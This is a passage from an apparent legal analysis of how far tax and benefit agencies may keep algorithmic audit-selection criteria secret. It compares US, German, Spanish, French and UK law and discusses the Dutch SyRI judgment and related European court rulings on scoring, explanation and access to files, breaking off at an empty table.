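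Federal courts disagree about whether FOIA's law enforcement exemption requires an agency to show that disclosure could help people evade the law when it withholds techniques, as it must for guidelines. In courts that don't require this for techniques, an agency need not show that risk if it persuades the judge that its risk score is a technique. It usually must still show that the technique is not already well known, so it would struggle to withhold the fact that it uses statistical scoring. The agency bears the burden of proof, as with any FOIA exemption, and the judge may inspect the records in private. FOIA covers only federal agencies, so a state office that scores food-benefit cases is subject to its own state's public records law.

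### Germany bans publication of the details

Since a 2016 reform, section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to use "risk management systems" to select returns for an official to review. Other returns can go through without human review. The code requires enough random checks, human review of every case the system selects, freedom for officials to select others, and regular tests of whether the system works. It prohibits publishing details of the system if that could endanger the uniform and lawful assessment of taxes.

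According to the government's explanation of the bill, Bundestag *Drucksache 18/7457*, the ban is meant to prevent taxpayers from fitting their returns to the system, which tax offices may also use to choose whom to audit on site. People cannot get around the ban through Germany's federal freedom of information law, because it excludes information whose release could harm a tax authority's supervisory work. A later provision, section 32a of the code, also limits what individuals can learn about their own cases. It lets tax offices withhold data protection notices if they would allow inferences about the design of a risk management system and make it much harder to discover relevant facts.

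Two associations of German judges criticized the plan while it was still a draft. Lutter and Kreth (2015), in *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme des Deutschen Richterbundes und des Bundes Deutscher Finanzrichterinnen und Finanzrichter*, accepted that the tax administration has an understandable interest in secrecy but raised two constitutional objections. One was that the plan conflicted with the separation of powers. They argued that only the legislature may decide how far automated filters replace the examination of individual cases, and that secret internal rules are not a sufficient legal basis. The earlier code had at least required a formal ordinance.

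The other objection concerned the constitutional right to effective legal protection. The government relied on a private procedure in which a court examines material that the taxpayer cannot see. Lutter and Kreth replied that someone must first request this procedure, and that a taxpayer who does not know that a secret instruction exists, or that it affected the case, has no reason to do so. They added that the tax court may not know which documents to demand. Their argument was about secret instructions for groups of cases, but they wrote that the same concerns applied to the risk systems. They also wanted tax offices to disclose, at least on request, any personal characteristics of the taxpayer or tax adviser, as opposed to facts such as the size of a deduction, that the system used and that could matter to the case.

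The Federal Constitutional Court has held that a tax can itself become unconstitutional if the rules for collecting it prevent it from being enforced evenly. In the bill, the government used this principle to defend the publication ban, concluding that the constitution obliges tax offices to protect even enforcement and that the ban does so. It argued that false returns would still run an adequate risk of detection because of the mandatory random checks and data from employers and other third parties. It also noted that the legislature may take limited staff and money into account, and that courts, audit offices and parliaments can obtain the details as long as they do not publish them.

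Under the procedural code for tax courts, a party in litigation can ask Germany's Federal Fiscal Court to examine withheld material privately and decide whether the refusal to disclose it was lawful. This answers the complaint that nobody outside the tax administration could check the system. It does not help taxpayers who don't know what to ask for, because the review still depends on a party's request.

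Others doubted that the system could enforce tax law evenly. The services union ver.di argued in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* (2016) that the reform would make tax procedure unconstitutional and that the German states had left their tax offices badly understaffed. In an abstract in the tax law journal StuW (2018), Sebastian Müller-Franken calls the risk systems open to attack and the weak point of the reform, and suggests that artificial intelligence would have to protect them.

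### Spain reserves the whole selection system

Spanish law goes further because it has no harm test. Article 116 of the General Tax Law requires the tax agency to draw up a control plan every year, keep it confidential and publish only the general criteria behind it. Agencia Tributaria's *Directrices Generales del Plan General de Control Tributario de 2011* (2011) notes that the implementing regulation also bars the agency from publishing or communicating the inspection plans within the control plan. The regulation, from 2007, bars disclosure of the computer tools and other systems that select people for inspection, both to taxpayers and to bodies outside the tax administration. It classifies the choice of a particular taxpayer as a preparatory step that the taxpayer cannot appeal.

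According to the official gazette (BOE, 2022), the agency sets its risk profiles in the confidential plan, and the guidelines published each year give their general direction. This level 2 disclosure tells taxpayers which areas the agency will look at but not how it ranks them.

The tax agency reads the rule broadly. A file from Spain's transparency authority, the Consejo de Transparencia (2024), shows that the agency refused to say even whether it had ever opened an inspection for a particular reason. It said it draws up its plan based on tax risk, opportunity, chance and any other criteria it considers relevant. Because this list is open-ended, an outsider cannot tell whether a given selection followed the plan. Soto Bernabeu, in *La importancia de la transparencia algorítmica*, connects this lack of transparency about tax algorithms with the principle that public authorities must not act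 arbitrarily.

Read literally, a regulation that bans disclosure to bodies outside the tax administration would also ban disclosure to the courts. But a regulation cannot override the constitutional right to judicial protection, so a judge would have grounds to demand the information anyway.

### France protects the detection of offences

France has no special secrecy clause for audit scores, but its code on relations between the public and the administration lets an agency refuse to release any document if doing so would harm the detection or prevention of offences "of any kind". An agency that can invoke this exception is also exempt from the French rules that would otherwise require it to mention an algorithm in an individual decision, explain it on request and publish the algorithm's rules online.

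The exception clearly covers a model that looks for tax fraud, which is an offence. It is less clear whether it covers the Caf's model, which predicts large overpayments rather than fraud specifically. The Caf can argue that some overpayments are fraudulent and that people who knew the variables could hide them, but this argument weakens as the model moves away from targeting fraud.

If an agency can remove the sensitive passages from a document, it must release the rest, so it might have to release the list of variables even if it can withhold their weights. Someone who is refused a document must ask the independent commission on access to administrative documents for a non-binding opinion before suing. The agency must explain its refusal, and the judge can order it to show the document to the court alone.

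### The United Kingdom weighs harm against the public interest

In the United Kingdom, section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information whose release "would, or would be likely to, prejudice" certain activities, including preventing or detecting crime, assessing or collecting tax, and official inquiries into whether someone has broken the law. A benefit agency can therefore rely on section 31 even if it is looking for mistakes rather than crimes. "Likely" means a real and significant risk, which need not exceed 50%.

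Besides showing harm, the authority must show that the public interest in keeping the information secret outweighs the public interest in releasing it. For example, publishing a model's variables might help a few people evade tax, but the authority might still have to release them because the public has a stronger interest in knowing whether the model treats ethnic groups differently. None of the other laws discussed here contains an express test of this kind for audit scores.

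An authority can also refuse to confirm or deny that it holds the information, if answering would cause harm and the same balance favors refusing. A tribunal has applied these rules to a request about the tax authority's use of AI. Anyone refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to the tribunal. Both can see the withheld material, and the tribunal can hold part of a hearing without the requester.

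### How the laws compare

| Law | Blanket or case by case | Who must prove harm | May a court see the details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax code, section 6103(b)(2) | Covers all selection standards, if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement | The IRS, in the Ninth Circuit; some courts review its decision only narrowly | Yes, in private |
| US FOIA, exemption 7(E) | Case by case, but some courts require no risk for techniques | The agency | Yes, in private |
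| German Fiscal Code, section 88(5) | Covers details whose publication could endanger even taxation | Not specified | Yes, in private |
| Spanish tax rules | Blanket | Nobody | Not on the regulation's wording |
| French access code | Case by case, for each part of a document | The agency must justify its refusal; the judge decides | Yes, in private |
| UK Act of 2000, section 31 | Case by case, with a public interest test | The authority | Yes, in private |

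The strictest of these rules protect tax authorities. The American amendment, the German clause and the Spanish regulation were written for tax, so benefit agencies generally have to rely on broader exceptions that require them to show some harm. In Germany and Spain, this widens the gap that the AI Act already leaves between benefit claimants and taxpayers.

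## The Dutch SyRI judgment

The Longs' case was about whether an agency could keep its selection data secret. A Dutch case raised the harder question for agencies of whether the state may score people at all while keeping the criteria secret. *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI, "system risk indication") linked government databases to pick out people, companies and addresses for fraud investigations. On February 5, 2020, The Hague District Court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

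### How SyRI worked

Dutch authorities were linking files in this way years before SyRI had its own law. In 2003, tax, benefit and labor bodies agreed to set up joint teams against fraud. A project that began in 2005 used water consumption figures to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. In 2014, an amendment to the SUWI Act, the law on the administration of work and income, gave SyRI a legal basis. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that Parliament passed the amendment without debate, although the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had objected that it hardly limited the data the state could collect.

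Under section 65 of the Act, two or more public bodies could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run a SyRI project. Eligible bodies included municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax office and the immigration service. A decree listed 17 categories of data they could supply, such as work, tax, property, housing, debts, education, benefits and whether a person had health insurance.

A foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities combined the files and replaced names, citizen numbers and addresses with codes. Software then compared the coded records with a risk model. If a record reached the cut-off, the foundation used a separate key file to restore the identity and sent the data to the ministry. Analysts at the labor inspectorate reviewed these cases and chose the ones worth investigating. The minister then sent a risk report on each chosen case to the bodies in the project,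 and to police and prosecutors if they asked and needed it for their work. Agencies could use a risk report to select cases, but not as the only basis for enforcement.

The state described the scoring only in outline. Each indicator carried points, and a case became a potential hit when its total reached the cut-off. The state said the points depended partly on how improbable the indicator was, so rarer circumstances scored higher. The Caf's model instead takes its weights from the results of random audits. Rarity alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a household can live in an unusual but lawful way.

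The state used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Five projects had started since 2015, most of them in poor neighborhoods of Rotterdam and nearby towns. According to The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*, the system flagged 1,263 addresses in Rotterdam as suspicious. SyRI was separate from the risk model that Rotterdam used on its own welfare recipients.

### What people could find out

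The law required the minister to announce each project in the Government Gazette. These announcements and the published list of data categories amounted to disclosure at levels 1 and 2. The explanatory documents gave a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that grew sharply within a year, or a welfare recipient with savings in an account that the tax office knew about but the municipality did not. The state kept secret the full list of indicators, the points, the cut-off and the data used in each project. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that it also refused to give Parliament the details because it feared they would become public and help fraudsters escape the analysis.

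Human Rights Watch (2020) wrote that individuals could not know or challenge their risk scores. A person could, however, ask whether the register of risk reports contained one about them. But nobody had to tell them that a report existed, or even that SyRI had processed their data, so few people would have had a reason to ask.

### The argument that people would adjust their behavior

A coalition of civil society groups sued the state in 2018, describing SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, a form of machine learning that finds its own patterns in data. The state replied that SyRI only compared existing records with a simple decision tree. The court could not determine which description was correct (para. 6.49), because the state had not disclosed the model or the indicators and had given the judges nothing they could verify. The state said it withheld this information because citizens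 who knew the indicators could adjust their conduct.

The court neither accepted nor rejected this reason. It called the secrecy a deliberate choice by the state and noted that the legislature had taken the same approach. It did not ask how many people would change their behavior, or whether the change would be gaming. Both probably depend on the indicator. A welfare recipient who learned about the bank account check could remove the mismatch by declaring the account to the municipality, as the state wants. Someone who learned that the model counted lock-up garages, another published example, could rent the next one in a relative's name.

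The state still lost because its secrecy prevented the court from confirming that the system was sound. Based on what ministers had told Parliament, the judges assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time (para. 6.51), but they noted that the legislation allowed it.

### Why a risk report was serious in itself

The legislation did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that the minister had submitted a risk report about them (para. 6.54). Some residents received a letter about a project in their district, but no law required it. People could learn of a report if an investigation followed, but they were not automatically told.

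The claimants argued that a risk report was an automated decision. The court found that a report had no legal effect but did have a "similarly significant effect" on a person's private life (para. 6.59), even if it never led to an investigation or penalty. The state could keep the report for two years, the project's participants could act on it, and police and prosecutors could obtain it.

The court found that selection by SyRI had a significant effect on a person even before any official visited. This matters for tax and benefit audits generally, because agencies often argue that selection changes nothing for the person selected. The court's reasons were specific to SyRI, however, and a score that an agency deletes after drawing up the month's audit list would be easier to defend.

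### The balance under Article 8

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. The state may interfere with it only in accordance with the law, for one of several listed aims, and as far as is necessary in a democratic society. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life (para. 6.42), so the main question was whether the state could justify it.

The court left open whether the legislation was clear and accessible enough to be a proper legal basis (para. 6.72). The European Court of Human Rights requires a law to be clear enough for people to regulate their conduct by it (para. 6.66). The Dutch state withheld the risk indicators so that people could not adjust their conduct to them. This does not directly conflict with the requirement, since people can know what the benefit rules require without knowing how the state looks for violations. But a ruling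 on this point might have established how much of a risk model belongs in the law itself.

On necessity, the court allowed the state "a certain" margin of appreciation, meaning some room to judge what its country needs (para. 6.73), but it still reviewed the legislation fully, not just for obvious errors (para. 6.43). It accepted that fraud created a pressing social need, citing uncontested state figures of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion a year in welfare fraud (para. 6.76). When the claimants objected that the SyRI projects had achieved nothing, the court answered that the state did not have to prove in advance that the system worked (para. 6.77). According to Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken's *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (2021), Dutch media had reported that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud. OpenGlobalRights'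 *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls this part of the ruling somewhat disappointing.

The court still had to decide whether the legislation struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life (para. 6.80). It gave the state credit for limiting who could take part, replacing names with codes, separating the matching from the analysis and setting deadlines for deleting data (para. 6.81). It also said that a state that applies new technologies has a special responsibility to strike the right balance (para. 6.84), partly because people find it hard to see how such a system affects them (para. 6.85).

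### Indicators, discrimination and paragraph 6.95

The first failing was a lack of transparency. The legislation did not specify which facts could justify a finding of increased risk (para. 6.87), and the state did not explain what evidence supported its examples (para. 6.88). The legislation also did not describe the type of algorithm or how the inspectorate had validated the model (para. 6.89). The court could not see how, without this information, people could defend themselves against a risk report, or how people without a report could know that the state had processed their data on correct grounds (para. 6.90).

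The court also considered transparency necessary for detecting discrimination (para. 6.91). It did not find that SyRI discriminated. It accepted that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate, but saw a risk that the system would make biased connections based on, for example, lower socioeconomic status or an immigration background (para. 6.93). Without access to the indicators and the model, nobody could assess whether the state had dealt with this risk (para. 6.94). The court considered the analysts' check for false positives insufficient because their method for making the final selection was also secret.

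In paragraph 6.95, the court held that the legislation gave too little basis for concluding that the interference was always proportionate, because outsiders could not examine the indicators or the model and the law offered no other protection to compensate. An agency can therefore read the ruling as allowing it to comply either by disclosing the indicators and the model or by keeping them secret and providing other protection.

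The court's treatment of data minimization gives some indication of which safeguards would be sufficient, though the court did not list them. This principle, which the court took from EU data protection law, limits personal data to what a purpose requires. The judges found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that SyRI could not process (para. 6.98). Each participating body assessed only whether its own data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the combination as a whole beforehand (para. 6.99). A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members had an interest in fighting fraud (para. 6.101). The state carried out only one data protection impact assessment, when it introduced the legislation, and could not explain why it did not do one for each project (para. 6.105).

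An independent body that examined the model and data before every project, even in confidence, would address several of these objections. It is unclear whether this review would be enough, because it would not notify people that they were the subject of a risk report.

### What the court did not decide

The court decided SyRI solely on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It expressly declined to rule on Article 6, which guarantees a fair trial, or Article 13, which guarantees an effective remedy (para. 6.107). The court did discuss whether people could defend themselves, but it did so to decide whether the interference with private life was proportionate. That discussion may explain why the judgment is sometimes described as a ruling on due process. Privacy First, one of the claimants, writes on its website that the system violated the right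 to due process, which the claimants argued but the court did not decide.

The court also declined to rule on the specific GDPR articles the claimants had invoked. It found that a risk report had the significant effect Article 22 requires, but left open whether the report was a solely automated decision and whether an exception applied (para. 6.60). The claimants had argued that removing false positives was not meaningful human involvement, while the state denied that it took automated decisions and said it met the exceptions in any case. SyRI therefore does not settle whether Article 22 covers an agency whose officials review a ranked list.

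Although the court found the SyRI legislation unlawful for its secrecy, it refused the claimants' request to order the state to disclose the risk models and indicators from two projects. It reasoned that a separate procedure was available before the administrative courts and that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not by itself oblige the state to disclose (para. 6.115). Appelman and colleagues note that the model was still unknown in 2021.

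### Responses to the judgment

The UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, Philip Alston, submitted a brief to the court. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), he warned that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society". The court mentioned his support for the claimants' argument that SyRI stigmatized neighborhoods (para. 6.92). Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the brief probably influenced the outcome. Dommering (2020), in a commentary in a Dutch law report (*NJ 2020/386*), describes the brief as apparently a first in Dutch proceedings.

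Dommering also observes that nobody harmed by SyRI took part in the case. Two well-known writers joined as claimants, but the court declared their claims inadmissible because they could not show a concrete link between SyRI and their own lives (para. 6.15). Because the state did not notify anyone, almost no individual could have shown such a link. Secrecy can therefore keep affected people out of court, and in this case only organizations had admissible claims.

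Legal scholars have criticized the reasoning more than the result. One objection is that the court used GDPR principles to interpret Article 8. Appelman and colleagues point out that the GDPR is EU law, while the Convention belongs to the separate legal system of the Council of Europe, and that the court could have applied the GDPR directly alongside Article 8. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius also find the approach odd but see no major problem. They suggest the court may have wanted to avoid a dispute about whether the GDPR covers every fraud investigation.

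A criticism that matters more for disclosure is that the court skipped the question of whether SyRI had a proper legal basis. Appelman and colleagues argue that this gave the secrecy some legitimacy, because it treated secrecy as a defect the state could repair with safeguards. *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI* (Rachovitsa and Johann) also warns that digital welfare projects are likely to fall short of the basic requirements of legality. On this view, a legislature should decide openly what a risk model may use, and confidential supervision cannot replace that decision.

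Appelman and colleagues also object that the court treated discrimination as a matter of transparency and safeguards. This could suggest that a technical fix is enough, when the deeper issue is whether the state should subject poor districts to such scrutiny at all. Publishing the indicators would give critics evidence that the court did not have, but it would not settle that issue.

### What followed, and how far the ruling binds

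Some municipalities, including Rotterdam, stopped using SyRI in 2019, while the case was pending. Privacy First reports that the government did not appeal, which made the judgment final.

Soon after the ruling, the government introduced a broader bill on data processing by partnerships of public bodies, the WGS, which it had already been preparing. Critics called it "Super SyRI". According to Appelman and colleagues, the version before the Dutch Senate in 2021 covered financial fraud, money laundering, organized crime and complex health and safety cases. It did not cover welfare fraud, but the government could add it by decree. In 2019 the Council of State had advised against such a framework law, preferring separate laws for each field. Opponents feared a repeat of the childcare benefit scandal, in which the tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Appelman and colleagues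 doubted that a framework law was compatible with the special responsibility described in the judgment, because it leaves most details to decrees and so limits debate about each system.

The court declared that section 65 and the chapter of the decree on SyRI had no binding effect on four organizations and the people whose interests they represent (para. 6.112). It left in place section 64, the general power to share data to combat fraud (para. 6.110). A UN press release reproduced in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020) inaccurately described the judgment as an order to halt SyRI immediately. In the release, Alston said that the judgment set "a strong legal precedent".

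The SyRI ruling does not bind other Dutch courts or foreign ones, and because the state did not appeal, no higher court has endorsed its reasoning. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider its immediate effects limited, since the court tied its conclusions to the circumstances of the case. The court also distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which courts had accepted the use of linked files to select inspections. Those cases involved a limited set of data and profiles justified by objective criteria (para. 6.102). A tax office that scores returns mainly on the figures in them could argue that its system is more like the ones in those cases than like SyRI.

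The reasoning may still persuade courts in other countries party to the Convention. Germany could argue that its mandatory random checks and its courts' power to examine the risk system privately compensate for the secrecy. Spain would have more difficulty, because its regulation bars disclosure of the selection tools even to bodies outside the tax administration. The Caf would have a good answer on transparency because it has published its code, but under the reasoning about risk reports, it would still have to explain why it does not tell households that a score selected them.

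## Other European rulings on scores, reasons and access to the file

The SyRI judgment left open whether a score counts as an automated decision when officials act on it, and did not order the state to disclose its model. Other European courts have partly addressed both issues, mostly in cases about credit and air travel. A few courts have also ruled on how tax offices choose whom to check.

### When a score counts as a decision

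In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA predicts how people will behave from the past behavior of others with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court. The German judges asked the EU's highest court whether the score itself fell under Article 22 of the GDPR.

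In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is already a decision about the person under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA was profiling people. To assess the score's effects, the judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refused loans to people with low scores in almost all cases. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

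The judges were worried that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA could call its scoring a preparatory act and would not have to explain it. The lender would have to explain the refusal but would generally not have the information to do so. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so scoring of this kind is unlawful unless a contract, the person's consent or a law with suitable safeguards permits it.

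Agencies rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, and the judgment sets minimum requirements for such a law. The law must require sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. It must at least let the person obtain human intervention, comment on the decision and challenge it, and it must respect the GDPR's general principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary. The German court had serious doubts about a national law that regulated the use of credit scores but not their creation. A tax code that lets officials select returns by risk without regulating how the office builds the model is open to the same objection.

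### Whether the test fits a list that officials work down

SCHUFA calculated the score and a bank acted on it, whereas a benefit office does both. The office has all the information, so it can argue that the gap the judges wanted to close does not exist in its case. But the judges also wanted to stop organizations from avoiding Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation, and agencies make much the same argument when they say that selecting someone for audit decides nothing.

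How strongly officials draw on a score can be measured partly by the share of the files it selects that they go on to audit. Suppose an office has time to audit the 100 files a model ranks highest. If officials audit 95 of them, the score determines who is audited almost as reliably as SCHUFA's score determined who got a loan. If they read all 100 first and drop 40, it does not. This share is separate from the model's share of all audits. The Caf's model accounts for only a small share of document checks, but it could still determine nearly every check in that share.

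A University of Antwerp commentary on a Slovak tax case argues that Article 22 does not suit audit selection. After a model picks out taxpayers, officials draft an audit plan, set priorities and estimate costs. These steps may change nothing for the taxpayer, but each one lets the tax office say that the decision was not solely automated. The commentary suggests that this is why nobody invoked Article 22 in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, although many victims recall officials telling them that an algorithm had targeted them. The SCHUFA judgment weakens this defense, because the judges asked how often the score prevailed and gave little weight to the human step that followed.

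A claimant would still have to show a significant effect. In the SCHUFA case, that effect was the refusal that usually followed the score. For a risk score, it would be the audit that usually follows, so the claim would depend on how intrusive the audit is. The SyRI court found a significant effect without requiring an audit, but its reasons were specific to that system. No court has yet applied the SCHUFA test to a ranked audit list, although a pending French case against the Caf's score could give judges the opportunity.

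### What the person must be able to understand

If Article 22 applies, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A dispute in Vienna over a €10-a-month phone contract established what this means. The phone company refused the contract to a woman known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The score it showed her suggested very good credit.

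In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough, and the ruling became final. The city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. CK sued again. The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check these answers, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

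The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) but did not adopt the expert's list. The agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because people need it to comment on the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement. The agency must explain even a complex model, and the person must be able to tell which of their data it used.

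The word "actually" was important in CK's case because the agency had shown her a favorable profile that differed from the one that led the phone company to refuse her. The agency had to give her the profile behind the refusal, as part of her ordinary right of access, and explain why the two differed. A benefit office that accurately described its model in general terms, but not the version that had scored the household, would fall short for the same reason.

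The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, states what would have had to differ for the score to fall below the threshold. The invented French couple scored 0.37 in a month when officials audited scores down to 0.35. They would have scored 0.28 without their son at home, 0.31 without the non-working partner, and 0.18 without the large top-up. Any one of these changes would have spared them the audit. The office would have to choose which to mention, and an explanation that mentioned only the son would be accurate but incomplete.

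The EU judgment does not forbid an agency from also supplying weights, as the French code requires, but sending the couple only a table of odds ratios or a link to the Caf's source code would not meet it.

Under the same judgment, an organization that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection regulator or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The judges held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a national legislature cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

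That reasoning makes tax secrecy laws that refuse everyone harder to defend. Spain's blanket rule looks more vulnerable than Germany's section 32a, which sets conditions for withholding data protection notices. But the judges were considering trade secrets and the rights of third parties. The GDPR allows restrictions for taxation and social security on a separate ground, and a government could argue that this gives it more freedom to withhold information. Any such restriction must still be necessary and proportionate, which is hard to show for a rule that applies regardless of the individual case.

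### Air passengers and the criteria they may not see

The EU's passenger data directive goes further toward secrecy, and the 2022 ruling on it by the Court of Justice of the European Union is the most detailed account of who may see what. Under the directive, a national unit compares air passengers' booking data with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The court upheld the directive but read strict conditions into it.

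Because the criteria must be "pre-determined", the unit may not use a self-learning system that changes them or their weights without human intervention (para. 194). The judges added that such technology is opaque, which might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone and could deprive that person of an effective remedy. The criteria must also include circumstances that count in a person's favor, and the unit must review the criteria regularly to reduce false positives. An official must review every match individually under objective rules, and the authorities must prefer the official's conclusion to the program's.

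The Caf would satisfy the ban on self-learning, since it keeps the same model unchanged for years and people decide when to replace it. A tax office that trained a large set of decision trees once and never updated it would also comply with the wording of the ban, but its model could still be too opaque to meet the concern about remedies.

During the administrative procedure, the authorities need not show the person the criteria or the programs (para. 210). But they must make sure that the person can understand how both work, well enough to decide whether to go to court and argue, for example, that the criteria discriminate. If the person sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The person must be able to examine them too, except where state security is threatened (para. 211). The unit's data protection officer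 must have access to the criteria, and the national data protection regulator may also examine them.

It is uncertain how far this applies to tax. The operative part of the ruling, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-817/19*, holds that the GDPR does not govern what the passenger unit does under the directive alone, so a claimant in a tax case could cite the safeguards only by analogy. The analogy is strong in one respect, because the judges accepted such wide screening on the ground that it targets terrorism and serious crime, and said that fighting crime in general can justify only interferences that are not serious. An agency looking for overpayments of €600 has a weaker reason both for extensive profiling and for keeping its criteria from a litigant.

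The passenger ruling gives a person the right to examine the grounds for a decision. When a tax office demands money, the ground is usually the undeclared income that the auditor found, and the score only explains why the auditor looked. The office therefore has a good argument that the selection criteria are not part of the file supporting the determination. If a court accepted this, the criteria would stay secret even in a lawsuit.

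### Rulings on how tax offices choose people

Two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court show how much this difference between determination and selection matters. Dutch municipalities tax homes on values that they estimate with the help of automated models. In a 2018 case about one such value, the court held that when a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions in that process open to inspection, so that the person can check and contest them. Otherwise the person cannot see how the authority reached the decision and is at a disadvantage in court. This duty is broader than Article 22 because it covers partly automated decisions. It brings disclosure close to levels 3 and 4 for the variables and assumptions that affect the value of the person's own home.

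The Dutch Supreme Court took a very different view of selection in December 2021, when it ruled that a correction to a tax return generally stands even if the tax office checked the return because of FSV, its register of fraud signals. An inspector may check any return, and the amount of tax due does not depend on why the inspector looked. The court made an exception for selection that violates a fundamental right, such as selection by origin or religion, in which case the office may lose the correction. The data protection authority later fined the office €3.7 million over the register.

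The exception does little for taxpayers who cannot find out why they were selected, because it gives them a reason to ask for the criteria but no right to see them. Under the two rulings, a Dutch homeowner can question the assumptions in a valuation model, but a taxpayer selected by a risk model has to bring some evidence of discrimination before the reason for the audit matters.

The Slovak Constitutional Court put much more weight on selection. Slovak law requires sellers to send data on every receipt to the tax administration in real time through the eKasa system. As Husovec explains in *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling*, the tax administration combined the receipts with other data to produce lists of risky businesses, which officials used to prioritize inspections. The law on receipts did not mention this use of the data.

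Thirty-three members of parliament challenged parts of the law in 2019, mainly objecting to a code on receipts that could identify the buyer. The government replied that buyers chose the code themselves and could leave it out. The data protection office saw no connection between the code and the law's aim of stopping sellers from underreporting sales. The Slovak Constitutional Court's *Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (2021) struck down only the clause on the buyer's code and rejected the rest of the petition. Some accounts, including the University of Antwerp's, describe the ruling as if it had also declared the use of eKasa unconstitutional.

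The passages on risk scoring are therefore part of the reasoning, not the order, but they are unusually direct. In the translation Husovec published, the judges found that automated assessment of a person interferes with that person's rights even if it has no consequences (para. 120). It made no difference that officials, not the system, decided whom to inspect (para. 130). They observed that an official will often correct the system's result too little or not at all. Parliament must authorize such scoring in a law, and a manager's decision to introduce it is not enough. The judges also warned that technology in public administration "cannot result in an impersonal state whose decisions are inexplicable".

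The judges wanted the law to provide transparency, protection for individuals and collective supervision. People must be able to find out, for example from a public register or a personal notice, that an automated system assessed them, how extensively and with what implications. An independent body must test the system before and during its use, because individuals should not have to correct systematic faults through their own cases. If an agency cannot correct errors or explain discriminatory effects, a court or another authority must be able to order changes or, as a last resort, stop the system.

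The judges wrote that neither trade secrets nor system security can justify denying effective access to the necessary information (para. 135). This does not clearly reject the claim that disclosure would lead to gaming, because the passage concerns software from outside suppliers and "necessary" is open to interpretation. The judges also noted that the constitutional protection of data is not always limited to natural persons, which could help small companies, since the GDPR does not cover them. The ruling has had a modest practical effect. Jancat, who describes the Slovak legislature as passive on automated decisions, reports that the tax administration uses both eKasa and a machine learning model that assesses the risk of VAT fraud.

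The European Court of Human Rights addressed selection in a case about tax inspections, *Italgomme Pneumatici and others v. Italy*, decided in February 2025. Tax officials and financial police had entered business premises to examine accounting records. The court found a violation of Article 8 of the Convention, which also protects business premises. Italian law gave the authorities almost unlimited discretion over when to enter and what to examine, and the businesses had no effective way to have a judge or another independent body review the inspection itself. The court indicated that Italy should set out the conditions for inspections in law and require officials to justify each inspection. Later in 2025, Italy amended its taxpayers' statute to require that inspection authorizations state reasons.

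The case affects agencies that use risk scores, although it did not involve one. If an inspector must give reasons for entering a shop, "a model ranked this business highly" gives a judge very little to review. The inspector would have to name the facts behind the score, such as purchases far out of line with declared sales. That is level 7 disclosure before any determination. The obligation follows from the intrusion into the premises, so it would not extend to an audit by post.

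### Disclosure in grades

These rulings point to a disclosure scheme in which each audience sees a different amount of information, though none of the courts ordered a tax or benefit agency to adopt a complete one. The table combines the requirements.

| Audience | What it sees | Levels | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
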